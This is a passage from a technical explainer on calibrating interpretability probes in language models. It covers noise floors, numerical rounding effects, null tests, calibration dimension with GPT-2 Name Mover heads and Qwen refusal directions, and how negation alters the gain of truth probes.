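| 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.7 and −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.34 and 0.26 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.31 and 0.29 |

The draws always differ by 0.08, which is a rough noise floor for these averages. At a gain of about 0.3, this corresponds to 0.08 ÷ 0.3 = 0.27 units of the target. A smaller edit changes the score by less than the difference between draws, and the smallest edit in the table is too small to determine even the sign of the gain. For the two gains to agree within 10%, they can differ by at most 0.03, so the edit must be at least 0.08 ÷ 0.03 = 2.7 units.

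Using four times as many prompts per draw would roughly halve the noise floor and allow edits half as large. Smaller edits help if the gain changes over a wide range. Two draws can also agree by luck, so more draws are worthwhile.

Draws that have parts in common understate the noise. Wilam's draws share their cores, and the resulting noise unit was too small to give reliable error margins, so Wilam calculates the margins by resampling the cores. Even then, the margins were too narrow for 33 of the 188 constructs. Changing the mixture of surroundings had a larger effect than redrawing them. Because the program had logged every draw, Wilam could re-weight the prompts to a different mixture, and this moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units. A noise floor measured on one kind of text may therefore be too low for another.

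### Running the same prompt again

Running the same prompt twice is the easiest way to estimate noise, but it can miss most of the noise. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and Wang (2026) found that, on tests of how well models call software tools, rewording prompts without changing their meaning produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning them. They scored outputs rather than activations, but a probe's score could easily vary in the same way.

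Reruns do reveal numerical noise. Computers round after each addition, and the order of the additions can depend on how many prompts they process together (the batch size), so the same prompt can give slightly different activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes that detect spam or the sentiment of film reviews in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size moved the activation vector at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3% of the vector's length, depending on the model.

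This rarely mattered at the end of the prompt, where 0.076% of the probes' yes-or-no verdicts changed between runs that differed in batch size or number format. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% changed, mainly because rounding had led the model to generate different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens differed, but in only 0.15% where they matched. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

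Scores are more informative than verdicts about a gain, because a verdict changes only if the score crosses a threshold. The probabilities from two runs had a correlation of 1.000 at the prompt and 0.961 at the 20th generated token. If both runs have the same mean and spread, a correlation of 0.961 implies a root-mean-square difference of √(2 × 0.039) = 0.28 standard deviations, which could hide the effect of a small edit. It is therefore safer to read both versions of a pair at the prompt, with the same number format and batch size.

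Khatri also found that rounding noise tends to be larger along directions in which the activations vary more. This is mildly reassuring for probes with large weights on directions with little variation, such as the least-squares probe for belief states, but Khatri compared only the 50 directions with the most variation.

### Known positives and shuffled labels

If a score doesn't change, the probe may not respond to the target, or the measurement may be broken. A known positive, a case where the measurement should find something, helps distinguish the two. Ferrara (2026) needed one in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* after altering the activations of eight open models and finding that the models' answers about whether anything had changed were no better than chance.

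Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations and tested it with the same procedure. The model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, with alterations that weren't in its training data. This shows that the procedure can register a correct report, but not that it would detect a faint one. For a gain, a good known positive is an edit about as small as the changes one hopes to measure.

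A linear probe also detected the alterations. On 48 held-out activations, its accuracy was 0.958 in Qwen (0.458 above chance) and 0.750 in Mistral-7B. To see how well a probe could do by luck, Ferrara shuffled the labels and refitted it 200 times for each model. The 95th percentile of these accuracies was 0.125 above chance, or 30 of 48 correct, which is also the 95th percentile for coin-flipping. Both real probes did much better.

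The original rule for passing this check required every shuffled probe to stay within 0.1 of chance, which Ferrara acknowledges was a mistake. The most extreme shuffled result gets more extreme as more shuffles are run, so a more careful test was more likely to fail. Comparing the real result with a percentile of the shuffled results avoids this problem.

The equivalent for a gain is to swap the original and edited versions in a random half of the pairs, recompute the average change, and repeat many times. This doesn't replace placebo edits, because if editing shifts the score regardless of the edit's content, the real average will still stand out from the averages computed after swapping.

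Beating shuffled labels doesn't show that the network computed anything either, because the words of the input may already predict the target. Garg re-examined four influential studies that had found representations of geography, the state of a board game, truth and users' demographics. He compared their probes with predictions from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

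Wilam runs nine checks before interpreting a profile, and a profile is interpreted only if it passes two of them. One compares it with a null made by shuffling the labels of sets A and B, and the other with a null made by comparing two halves of the same set. On the 31 constructs with the necessary data, the real profile was typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the first null and 12.8 times that of the second. The other seven checks limit what one can conclude. For example, adding code before a `for` loop noticeably changed the readings of 49% of its neurons, so loops in prompts of different lengths aren't comparable. Both null checks had also passed before Wilam discovered that the code for four of the checks had matched activations to the wrong prompts, so a pass doesn't prove that the code is right.

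### When the comparison itself is wrong

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes measurements that gave plausible but false readings. They all come from one research programme on how four open models represent refusal and morality, and most of the failures appeared in only one or two of the models.

One test failed because of the choice of token. It measured how much of a given direction lay within a space spanned by three "moral" directions, at the last control token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B. Other moral directions should have scored high, but their overlap was only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low overlap at that token was therefore no evidence that a direction was unrelated to morality.

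The activations there vary in few dimensions, which the participation ratio measures:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Equal variance in 15 directions and none elsewhere gives 15. The ratio was 14.7 at the control token and above 40 at tokens from the request itself. A random direction has a typical overlap of √(3 ÷ 14.7) = 0.45 with three directions out of 14.7, but only 0.05 with three out of 1,000. The position isn't useless for every purpose, since Claude's emotion probes responded to the drug dose at a similar token.

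Very large activation entries caused another failure. At some tokens, a single entry accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson drew random comparison directions with the same covariance as the activations. This is usually a sensible choice, but here nearly all of them pointed along that entry. In Qwen, the 95th percentile of the cosine between two random directions was 0.995, so even a cosine of 0.9 between two real directions would not stand out from chance. The large entry had little influence at Llama's last control token, so researchers need to check for this problem at the token where they apply the probe.

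The usual fix is to standardise each entry by dividing it by its standard deviation, as Wilam does with neurons, but this can also remove differences in variance that carry the signal. In one test of a refusal direction, standardising gave an overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the controls. Removing the largest entries instead gave 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. The two fixes led to opposite conclusions, and the comparison doesn't show which was right. Reblitz-Richardson recommends moving to another token or prompt format when this happens.

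Differences in scale can also mislead comparisons between layers. An earlier paper from the programme reported that a measure of fragility was 7 to 15 times as large in late layers as in early ones. After correcting for the overall size of the activations, the ratio was only about 2. Someone found the mistake while rereading the results after publication, not through any of the checks. Gains along directions of equal length can mislead in the same way, because a layer with larger activations will tend to give a larger gain.

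## Attention heads in GPT-2 and refusal in Qwen: when one correction factor is enough

The noise floor limits how small a calibrating change can be. *Mechanistic Tomography*, a single-author preprint by Erramilli from August 2026, examines how large the change can be, how many correction factors a set of measurements needs, and when no number of factors is enough. The paper is about activation interventions and model outputs, so its lessons apply to input edits and probes only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because in both cases a researcher makes a known change, records a number and wants to predict the number for the next change.

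### One equation for many measurements

A researcher who wants to know how much each part of a network affects the output can change the parts one at a time or several at once. Changing several at once gives a weighted sum of their effects. Erramilli writes a set of such measurements as

y = Ax + w

Each row of A lists how much one measurement changed each component, x lists each component's unknown effect per unit of change, y lists the measured responses, and w is the difference between y and the weighted sums Ax.

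Suppose two components have effects of 0.5 and −0.2. Raising both by one unit changes the output by 0.3, and raising the first while lowering the second changes it by 0.7. Half the sum of these responses is 0.5 and half their difference is −0.2, so two measurements recover both effects. If we always raised both components equally, we would learn only that the effects sum to 0.3, no matter how many measurements we took.

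For a probe, each row of A would list the known changes in the features, and x would be one row of the response matrix, containing the probe's gain and cross-sensitivities. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues also build a response matrix, but their "susceptibilities" measure how a network component responds to a shift in the whole data distribution, for example towards code from GitHub, rather than to an edit of a single input or activation.

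### How large the change should be

The response to a change of size ε has a straight-line part proportional to ε and a curved part that grows roughly as ε². Dividing by ε leaves the straight-line part constant, while the error from the curved part grows with ε. Any fixed error in the difference between the two runs becomes larger when ε is small. Erramilli combines these in a bound:

|w| ≤ ½Lκ²ε + τ/ε + ν

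Here L limits how sharply the response curves, κ² is the average squared length of the activation change when ε is 1, τ is the error in the difference before the division, and ν is the remaining sampling error. With invented values of ½Lκ² = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the terms that depend on ε are:

| Size of change, ε | Curvature error | Magnified noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.401 |
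| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.202 |

The sum is smallest when the two errors are equal, at ε = √(2τ ÷ Lκ²) = 2. Using the same prompt for both runs reduces τ, for the same reason that counterfactual pairs help.

The formula doesn't give a setting, because Erramilli never estimates L or τ for a real network. It also assumes that the change can shrink smoothly towards zero, which a word swap can't do. For responses without a usable derivative, Erramilli relies on held-out interventions of the size one intends to use, and this is a sensible precaution for probes too.

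### Calibration dimension

Suppose a method that takes little compute predicts effects of 1, 2 and 4 for three components, but the measured effects are 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8. Multiplying every prediction by 0.7 corrects them all. If the third effect were 4.8 instead, its prediction would need a separate factor of 1.2. If the third effect were 2.8 when the first component is active and zero when it isn't, no single factor would correct its prediction in both cases.

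Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of fitted corrections that brings the error on held-out interventions within a set tolerance. Before fitting, the researcher chooses which corrections to allow, in order of increasing complexity, and sets the tolerance no lower than the noise floor. A calibration dimension of zero means that the original predictions need no correction, one means that they need a single gain, and higher values mean, for example, that they need separate gains for different groups of components. If the allowed corrections cannot express the true response, some error remains even with unlimited noiseless data.

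The definition uses held-out interventions because a wrong model can still fit the measurements used to build it, especially if those measurements came from interventions that always changed the same components together.

Erramilli tested the single-gain case on a small transformer trained on two independent hidden Markov models, processes of the same kind as Mess3. Each of the 32 components was a combination of a layer and a token position. The low-compute method was attribution patching, which uses the gradient to predict the effect of changing each component and needs only one backward pass. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but at ε = 8 the network saturated, so the real responses were smaller than predicted.

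| Size of change | R² with the gradient alone | R² with one fitted gain | R² with sparse recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

These figures are averages over held-out interventions. Sparse recovery, the comparison method, estimates the effects from real interventions instead of the gradient and assumes that only a few components matter. At ε = 8, a single correction factor closed about 94% of the gap between the gradient and sparse recovery.

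Eight interventions were enough to fit the gain well, with an R² of 0.951 at ε = 5 and 0.948 at ε = 8. The gain also worked on new sequences. When Erramilli fitted it on two batches and tested it on a third, R² was 0.959 at ε = 8. But every batch came from the same process and the same trained network, so this is weak evidence about whether a gain carries over to a different kind of text.

### A term that single changes cannot reveal

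The two-feature example from the start assumed that the effects of the two features on each probe's score add together. Probe A's score rose by 0.3 per unit of A and 0.1 per unit of B, while probe B's rose by 0.05 per unit of A and 0.4 per unit of B. Raising A by 2 and B by 1 therefore raised probe A's score by 0.7 and probe B's by 0.5.

Now suppose the network combines the features, so that probe A's score also gains 0.2 times the product of the two changes. The product is 2 × 1 = 2, so the score rises by another 0.4, to 1.1. Probe B's score still rises by 0.5. Inverting the old response matrix now gives

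- change in A = (0.4 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 0.115 = 3.39
- change in B = (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.1) ÷ 0.115 = 0.83

The reading for A is 70% too high, and the reading for B is 17% too low even though probe B has not changed.

Repeating the original calibration can't reveal the fault, because it changes only A or only B at a time. One of the two changes is always zero, so their product is zero, and any number of these edits, of any size, would give exactly the old matrix. Erramilli proves the general version for activations, including the extreme case where neither component has any effect by itself and the whole response comes from the pair.

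Raising A and B together by one unit each reveals the term. The old matrix predicts that probe A's score will rise by 0.4, but it rises by 0.6. Dividing the extra 0.2 by the product of the changes, 1 × 1, gives the missing coefficient, 0.2. Measuring the gain for A again after raising B by one unit would also work, because the gain would then be 0.5 instead of 0.3.

With the coefficient known, the equations to solve are

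0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2ab = 1.1

0.05a + 0.4b = 0.5

They have two solutions. One is the true change, a = 2 and b = 1. The other is a = 19.5 and b = −1.19, which is easy to reject here because it's far outside the calibration range. In other cases the solutions might be closer together, and two scores wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

Joint changes alone aren't enough either. If every edit raises both A and B by one unit, the score rises by 0.6 each time, and we can't tell how much of that comes from A, from B or from the pair. A calibration needs edits of A alone, of B alone and of both.

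The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Erramilli built an artificial system of 64 components, which has 2,016 possible pairs, and gave it four effects, some from single components and some from pairs. Methods without pair terms stayed below an R² of 0.5 on held-out interventions, even after 256 measurements with little noise. A method with pair terms found the right pairs and predicted well after 64 to 72 measurements, each of which changed many components at once. It needed so few measurements because only a few pairs mattered, which was true here by construction and may not be true in a language model. With more noise, the method could still identify the right pairs even when it estimated their effects too poorly to predict well.

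Whether a pair term is needed also depends on which features are listed. One transformer was compiled from a known program that detects the token A followed by B. With the current and previous tokens as separate features, a model without pair terms explained only about half the variance in the detector. Adding the product of the two features raised R² to 1, as did using the network's own "A then B" feature without a product. Someone calibrating a probe could similarly treat a troublesome combination as a single feature and edit it directly.

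### Name Movers and their backups in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has a well-studied mechanism in which pair effects are large. The mechanism is used to complete prompts such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the next word should be "Bob". The model gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

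Much of the work happens in attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier research identified three groups of heads that affect the answer directly:

- Three Name Movers attend to "Bob" and raise its score.
- Eight Backup Name Movers can do the same job, and matter mostly when the Name Movers are missing.
- Two Negative Name Movers lower the score of names that earlier heads have begun to copy. One hypothesis, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) mentions, is that this hedges against overconfident errors.

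Erramilli measured the margin between the two names, which is the model's score for "Bob" minus its score for "Alice" before the scores are converted to probabilities. To remove a head, Erramilli replaced its output with the head's average output over similar prompts.

| Groups removed together | Sum of the separate changes in margin | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers and Backup Name Movers | −0.463 − 0.350 = −0.813 | −1.869 |
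| Name Movers and Negative Name Movers | −0.304 + 2.270 = +1.966 | +0.136 |

(The top row comes from one prompt template and the bottom row is an average over eight, which is why the effect of removing the Name Movers differs.)

Removing the Name Movers and their backups together does more than twice the damage you would expect from removing each group separately. The backups add little while the Name Movers are intact, but partly replace them once they are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head's direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the Name Movers were removed.

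The other pair interacts even more strongly. Removing the Negative Name Movers alone raises the margin by 2.27, because they were suppressing "Bob". Without the Name Movers, the negative heads have much less to suppress, so removing them as well barely raises the margin. Adding the two separate effects gives a prediction that is wrong by 1.83. When Erramilli set the heads' outputs to zero instead of to their average, the error was similar, at 1.68.

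Backup can also make an important component look useless. In *MURANO* (2026), replacing the outputs of the three Name Movers with their averages changed the margin only from 3.484 to 3.520. But when the study replaced heads' outputs one head at a time with those from a corrupted prompt, replacing any of these three lowered the margin more than replacing any other head. Input edits could have the same problem. If a sentence marks someone's gender with both a noun and a pronoun, changing only one of them may barely change the output of a gender probe that would respond strongly to changing both.

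### Predicting new combinations of heads

Removing whole groups tests only the extremes, so Erramilli also removed 239 combinations of heads, fitted models to some of them and predicted the effects of the others. The starting model gave each group its own response curve, so that removing four backup heads could have more than twice the effect of removing two. This model reached an R² of 0.752.

| Interaction added to the model | Held-out R² | Mean absolute error |
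|---|---|---|
| None | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| Name Movers × Backup Name Movers | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| Name Movers × Negative Name Movers | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| Backup × Negative Name Movers | 0.754 | 0.386 |
| All three | 0.907 | 0.236 |

Adding one pair term cuts the error by a third. Separate gains couldn't have done this, because the starting model already included something more flexible than a gain for each group.

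The backup interaction was large when both groups were missing entirely, but it adds little here because most of the tested combinations don't come close to that extreme. A calibration should therefore use the combinations that the probe will be used on. An interaction that is large in a special test may hardly matter in use, and the reverse could also happen.

The prediction test used only one prompt template. Even in the group tests, pairs didn't account for the full effect, because a further effect of 0.32 appeared only when all three groups were missing. Better predictions also may not lead to better decisions about which heads to change. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests predictions and decisions separately on the same groups.

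*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) includes a control on this task. It swaps the outputs of two Name Movers at seven strengths, from 0.25 to 4 times a full swap, and compares ten heads in later layers with ten in earlier layers. The swap can't affect the earlier layers, so any response there must be an error. Probes on left-to-right models allow a similar check with no extra work. An edit can't affect activations at tokens before it, so any shift in the probe's score there must be numerical noise or a bug.

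### Refusal in Qwen

In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, pair terms made no detectable difference. Erramilli used prompts that were harmful or merely looked harmful, and compared the log probability of four typical refusal openings with that of four compliant openings. The interventions added directions that separate harmful from benign prompts, one in each of eight layers, in 401 combinations. Erramilli calibrated at strengths of 0.5 and 1, then ran the final test at 0.75 with 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts.

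An additive model with scale corrections reached a held-out R² of 0.983. Adding all 28 products of two layers raised R² to 0.984 but also raised the mean absolute error by 0.29%. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −3.6% to 5.7%. Its upper end is slightly above the 5% that Erramilli had set in advance as worth having, so a useful benefit is unlikely but not impossible.

Even in this simple case, the additive model has 20 fitted numbers. It shows that the effects are additive, but not that one gain corrects them all. The test strength also lies between the two calibration strengths, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for a stronger intervention.

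The interventions in Qwen may have been too weak to show interactions. The reported error and R² imply that the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036, while changes to the heads in GPT-2 moved the margin by as much as 2.3. If the units are comparable, we would expect additivity, because almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range. The result is therefore good evidence for stopping at the additive model at those strengths, but only weak evidence that refusal in Qwen is additive in general.

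### Straight and curved corrections

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, come closer to calibrating a probe with known inputs, though they work with images and a nonlinear network. In their main test, an encoder turns a simulated scene of a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp into seven numbers, one for the state of each object. They set one object's state to a known value, generate the image and record the encoder's number. Keeping the encoder fixed, they then fit a correction to each of its outputs using 896 such images.

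They compare leaving the output z alone, an affine correction gz + b, which adjusts gain and offset, and a nonlinear correction:

T(z) = gz + b + Σ wₖ tanh(z − κₖ)

The five tanh terms can bend the line around the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Requiring g to exceed the sum of the absolute weights |wₖ| keeps the curve rising everywhere. The curve therefore has no flat stretches, unlike the one from isotonic regression, and each corrected value corresponds to exactly one raw value.

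| Correction | Error in reading the state | Error in predicted effects, moderate changes | Error in predicted effects, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Affine | 14.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Nonlinear | 12.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

(All errors are mean squared errors in standardised units, times 1,000. The predicted effects are changes in the other objects when one is set to a new value.)

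The affine correction accounts for most of the improvement in reading. The choice between affine and nonlinear hardly matters for predicting effects. There were only three training runs, and using either correction was better than using none in just two of them.

The nonlinear correction is more useful when the error is curved. To test this, Ding and colleagues deliberately distorted the encoder's outputs. When they replaced z with 1.2z + 0.1, the reading error was 114.4 without correction, 15.4 with an affine correction and 13.0 with a nonlinear one. When they used a cubic distortion, z + 0.08z³, the error was 61.4 without correction, 22.1 with the affine correction and 17.8 with the nonlinear one.

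The corrections helped less on images in which nobody had set the object directly. For objects set to a known value, the affine correction reduced the reading error from 23.6 to 15.2, and the nonlinear one reduced it to 13.0. On ordinary images, the affine correction reduced the error only from 36.9 to 33.3, and the nonlinear one only to 35.1. When Ding and colleagues compared only values that were common in every type of image, the nonlinear correction was best throughout. It probably did worse on ordinary images because a flexible curve is unreliable at values that were rare in the calibration.

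Better readings don't guarantee better predictions either. Retraining both the encoder's final layer and the network that turns states back into images on the same known values lowered the reading error to 11.4, but raised the effect errors to 10.0 for moderate changes and 20.4 for large ones. In a second simulation, with gears, both corrections slightly improved the readings and worsened the predicted effects, though that test had only two training runs.

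All these corrections adjust one number at a time, so none can remove an interaction. In the two-feature example, probe A's score rises by 1.1 both when A rises by 2 and B by 1, and when A rises by 3.67 and B stays the same. Any curve fitted to that score must give the same reading in both cases.

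## Truth and negation: when one feature changes the effect of another

Changing "Australia" to "France" makes "The city of Paris is in Australia" true and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false. A good truth probe should score the first sentence higher after the change and the second lower. Many truth probes fail this test because "not" changes their gain and sometimes reverses its sign. This is a natural example of the interactions that required pair terms in GPT-2.

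### Probes fitted on simple statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote statements in which little varies except truth. In their city dataset, each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They chose these wrong countries so that a statement ending in "China", for example, isn't unusually likely to be true. Other datasets cover Spanish words and number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark also negated the city and Spanish statements by inserting "not". They ran all the statements through three Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at the full stop.

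Their simplest probe is the mass-mean probe without the covariance correction, so its weights are the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones. They also fitted probes by logistic regression. Earlier classifiers trained only on affirmative statements (those without "not") had failed on negated ones, and plots of the activations suggested why. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and the negated statements separate along the same direction but with true and false swapped. Some layers later the two directions from false to true are perpendicular, and later still they align.

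Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent whether the city and country are closely associated. Paris is associated with France whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a close association indicates truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Similarly, the probability that the largest model assigns to a statement correlates with truth at 0.85 for the city statements and at −0.63 for their negations.

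### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put this into an equation. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct and used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and inventors, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They approximate the activation at the last token of a statement by

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The mean activation μ depends on the topic and on whether the statements are negated. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a second direction whose relation to truth reverses when the statement is negated. Both vectors come from a least-squares fit.

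Suppose an edit makes a false statement true without changing the topic or the polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). The mean μ and the probe's constant cancel, so the score changes by

w·(t_G + p·t_P) − w·(−t_G − p·t_P) = 2(w·t_G + p·w·t_P)

This is the gain per flip from false to true. Some invented values show how much it can vary:

| w·t_G | w·t_P | Gain, affirmative | Gain, negated |
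|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

If we calibrate the middle probe on affirmative statements, we divide later score changes by 3.6, so a full flip in a negated statement reads as 0.4 ÷ 3.6 = 0.11 of a flip. The last probe's score falls when a negated statement becomes true. Averaging over equal numbers of affirmative and negated edits would hide these differences, because the average gain is 2 in every row.

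Some statements have no clear polarity. In Llama 3, true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P, so p is effectively zero and the gain would be 2 for all three probes. A calibration on ordinary affirmative statements would be wrong for these comparisons too, even though they don't contain "not".

Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models. After averaging over the statements in each topic, two directions accounted for more than 60% of the remaining variance, but only about 10% in the raw activations. A single edit can therefore move the score by much more or less than the equation predicts.

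### Adding "not" is a poor calibration edit

Inserting "not" flips both a statement's truth and its polarity, so the product τ·p stays the same and t_P drops out of the change in score. The score changes by −2(w·t_G) + c for a true statement and by +2(w·t_G) + c for a false one, where c is the effect of switching from the affirmative mean to the negated one.

With w·t_G = 1 and c = 0.5, the two changes are −1.5 and 2.5. Half their difference is 2, again the same for all three probes in the table. Finding the interaction requires changing the country while keeping the "not" fixed, once in affirmative statements and once in negated ones.

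### The balance shifts from layer to layer

A mass-mean probe fitted only on affirmative statements has w = 2(t_G + t_P). Putting this into the formula for the gain gives

- affirmative gain = 4|t_G + t_P|²
- negated gain = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The sign of the negated gain therefore depends on which vector is longer. This explains the rotation Marks and Tegmark saw. The lines for affirmative and negated statements point in broadly opposite directions when t_P is longer, are at right angles when the lengths are equal, and align as t_P shrinks.

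Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed this process through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a logistic probe on affirmative city statements at each layer and tested it on negated ones. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

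At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.10. If the two vectors are perpendicular and these shares reflect their squared lengths, a mass-mean probe's gain on negated statements would be (0.10 − 0.38) ÷ (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58 times its gain on affirmative statements. At layer 12, both shares were about 0.33, so the same calculation gives a gain of zero on negated statements. In later layers, t_G accounted for a larger share than t_P.

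Layer 12 is also the layer Bürger and colleagues studied in Llama 3. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the computation rather than a universal property of truth directions. The equation can still be useful at other layers, but the lengths of its two vectors must be remeasured at each one. They also found that truth directions for arithmetic appear later than those for simple facts, and that telling the model to judge correctness changes the directions.

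*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Its hypothesis was that transfer depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, the probes transferred strongly across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering benchmarks. The paper probed each model only at the layer chosen as the best, so it could easily have missed a reversal in earlier layers.

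### Fitting on both kinds of statement

If a probe is to output τ for affirmative and negated statements alike, its score has to rise by 2 when either becomes true:

2(w·t_G + w·t_P) = 2

2(w·t_G − w·t_P) = 2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w·t_P = 0, so w·t_G = 1. Training on a balanced mixture therefore pushes the probe towards a direction orthogonal to t_P, where its gain is the same for both polarities.

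A probe along t_G alone discards a signal that is useful in affirmative statements. Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular, both have length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along t_G + t_P, true and false affirmative statements are 2.83 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about 8%. Along t_G alone, they are 2 apart and the error is about 16%. The higher error is usually worth accepting, because a probe along t_G + t_P does no better than chance on negated statements.

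The drawback seems to be smaller in practice. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum report on probes in Llama-2-13B-chat, a *Geometry of Truth* co-author writes that adding negated statements to the training data usually made transfer to other affirmative datasets a bit worse. The effect on activation interventions was mixed. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to a 13-billion-parameter model's activations on false statements about Spanish words, to make the model treat them as true. The mass-mean direction trained on city statements closed 77% of the gap to true statements, and adding negated city statements to the training data raised this to 85%. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered the figure from 71% to 26%, although the probe's accuracy on the Spanish statements rose.

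A stable gain also does not determine the offset. Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. Their classifier therefore finds t_G, then a direction that separates the two polarities, and fits a logistic regression to the activations' coordinates along both directions. On unseen topics it was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression. On 104 clearly honest or dishonest replies from role-plays, such as one in which an estate agent hides termites, it was 93.8% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

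Even this classifier mislabelled about 200 city statements, all of them false, when it had been trained on the other topics. The threshold was wrong, since t_G ranked every true city statement above every false one. Calibrating on pairs of statements wouldn't have revealed the error, because the offset cancels within each pair.

### XORs of arbitrary features

The exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. The product τ·p is +1 for statements that are either true or negated but not both, so t_P is a direction for "true XOR negated". Conversely, if the early layers represent whether a city and country belong together, then truth is the XOR of that feature and "negated".

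A linear probe can read an XOR only if the network has already combined the two features. Combining truth with negation has an obvious use, but Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found readable XORs that had no apparent use. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, and a linear probe on Llama-2-13B could read "starts with Alice XOR contains not". He ran the experiment to refute a claim by another researcher, Rohin Shah, that models would represent such XORs, and he conceded that Shah was right.

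This can hurt transfer because an XOR can be indistinguishable from the target in the fitting data. Suppose someone fits a probe for feature a on texts where feature b is always false. In those texts, a and "a XOR b" always have the same value, so the probe can put weight on both directions. When b is true, the XOR part reverses. If each part contributes 1 to the probe's response during fitting, the gain is 2(1 + 1) = 4 when b is false and 2(1 − 1) = 0 when b is true.

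The usual remedy is to vary b in the training data, as with negation. But b could be any feature the network represents, and N features have about 2^N XORs, counting those of three or more features. Twenty features give about a million XORs, far too many to balance.

### Why probes transfer anyway

Truth probes still work after many changes of text, whereas they would fail after almost any change if every XOR were as strong as the features it combines. In Marks's own data, a truth probe fitted on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:". *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets, and 36% of the probes from middle and late layers reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the new dataset.

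The main reply in the discussion under the XOR post is that XOR directions vary much less than the directions of basic features, so probes give them little weight. This protects a probe's accuracy more than its gain. Suppose the XOR direction has a tenth of the target's variance. A mass-mean probe's gain is then proportional to 1 + 0.1 while b stays as it was in training and to 1 − 0.1 once b changes, a fall of 18%. Few yes-or-no answers would change, but a calibrated reading would be 18% too low.

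Another commenter suggests that the network doesn't compute the XOR separately. If an attention head carries information about both features, each may come through more weakly when the other is present. The network then represents feature a slightly differently depending on feature b, and a probe can pick up that difference as an XOR. On this account, the XOR direction and a context-dependent gain are two descriptions of the same interference.

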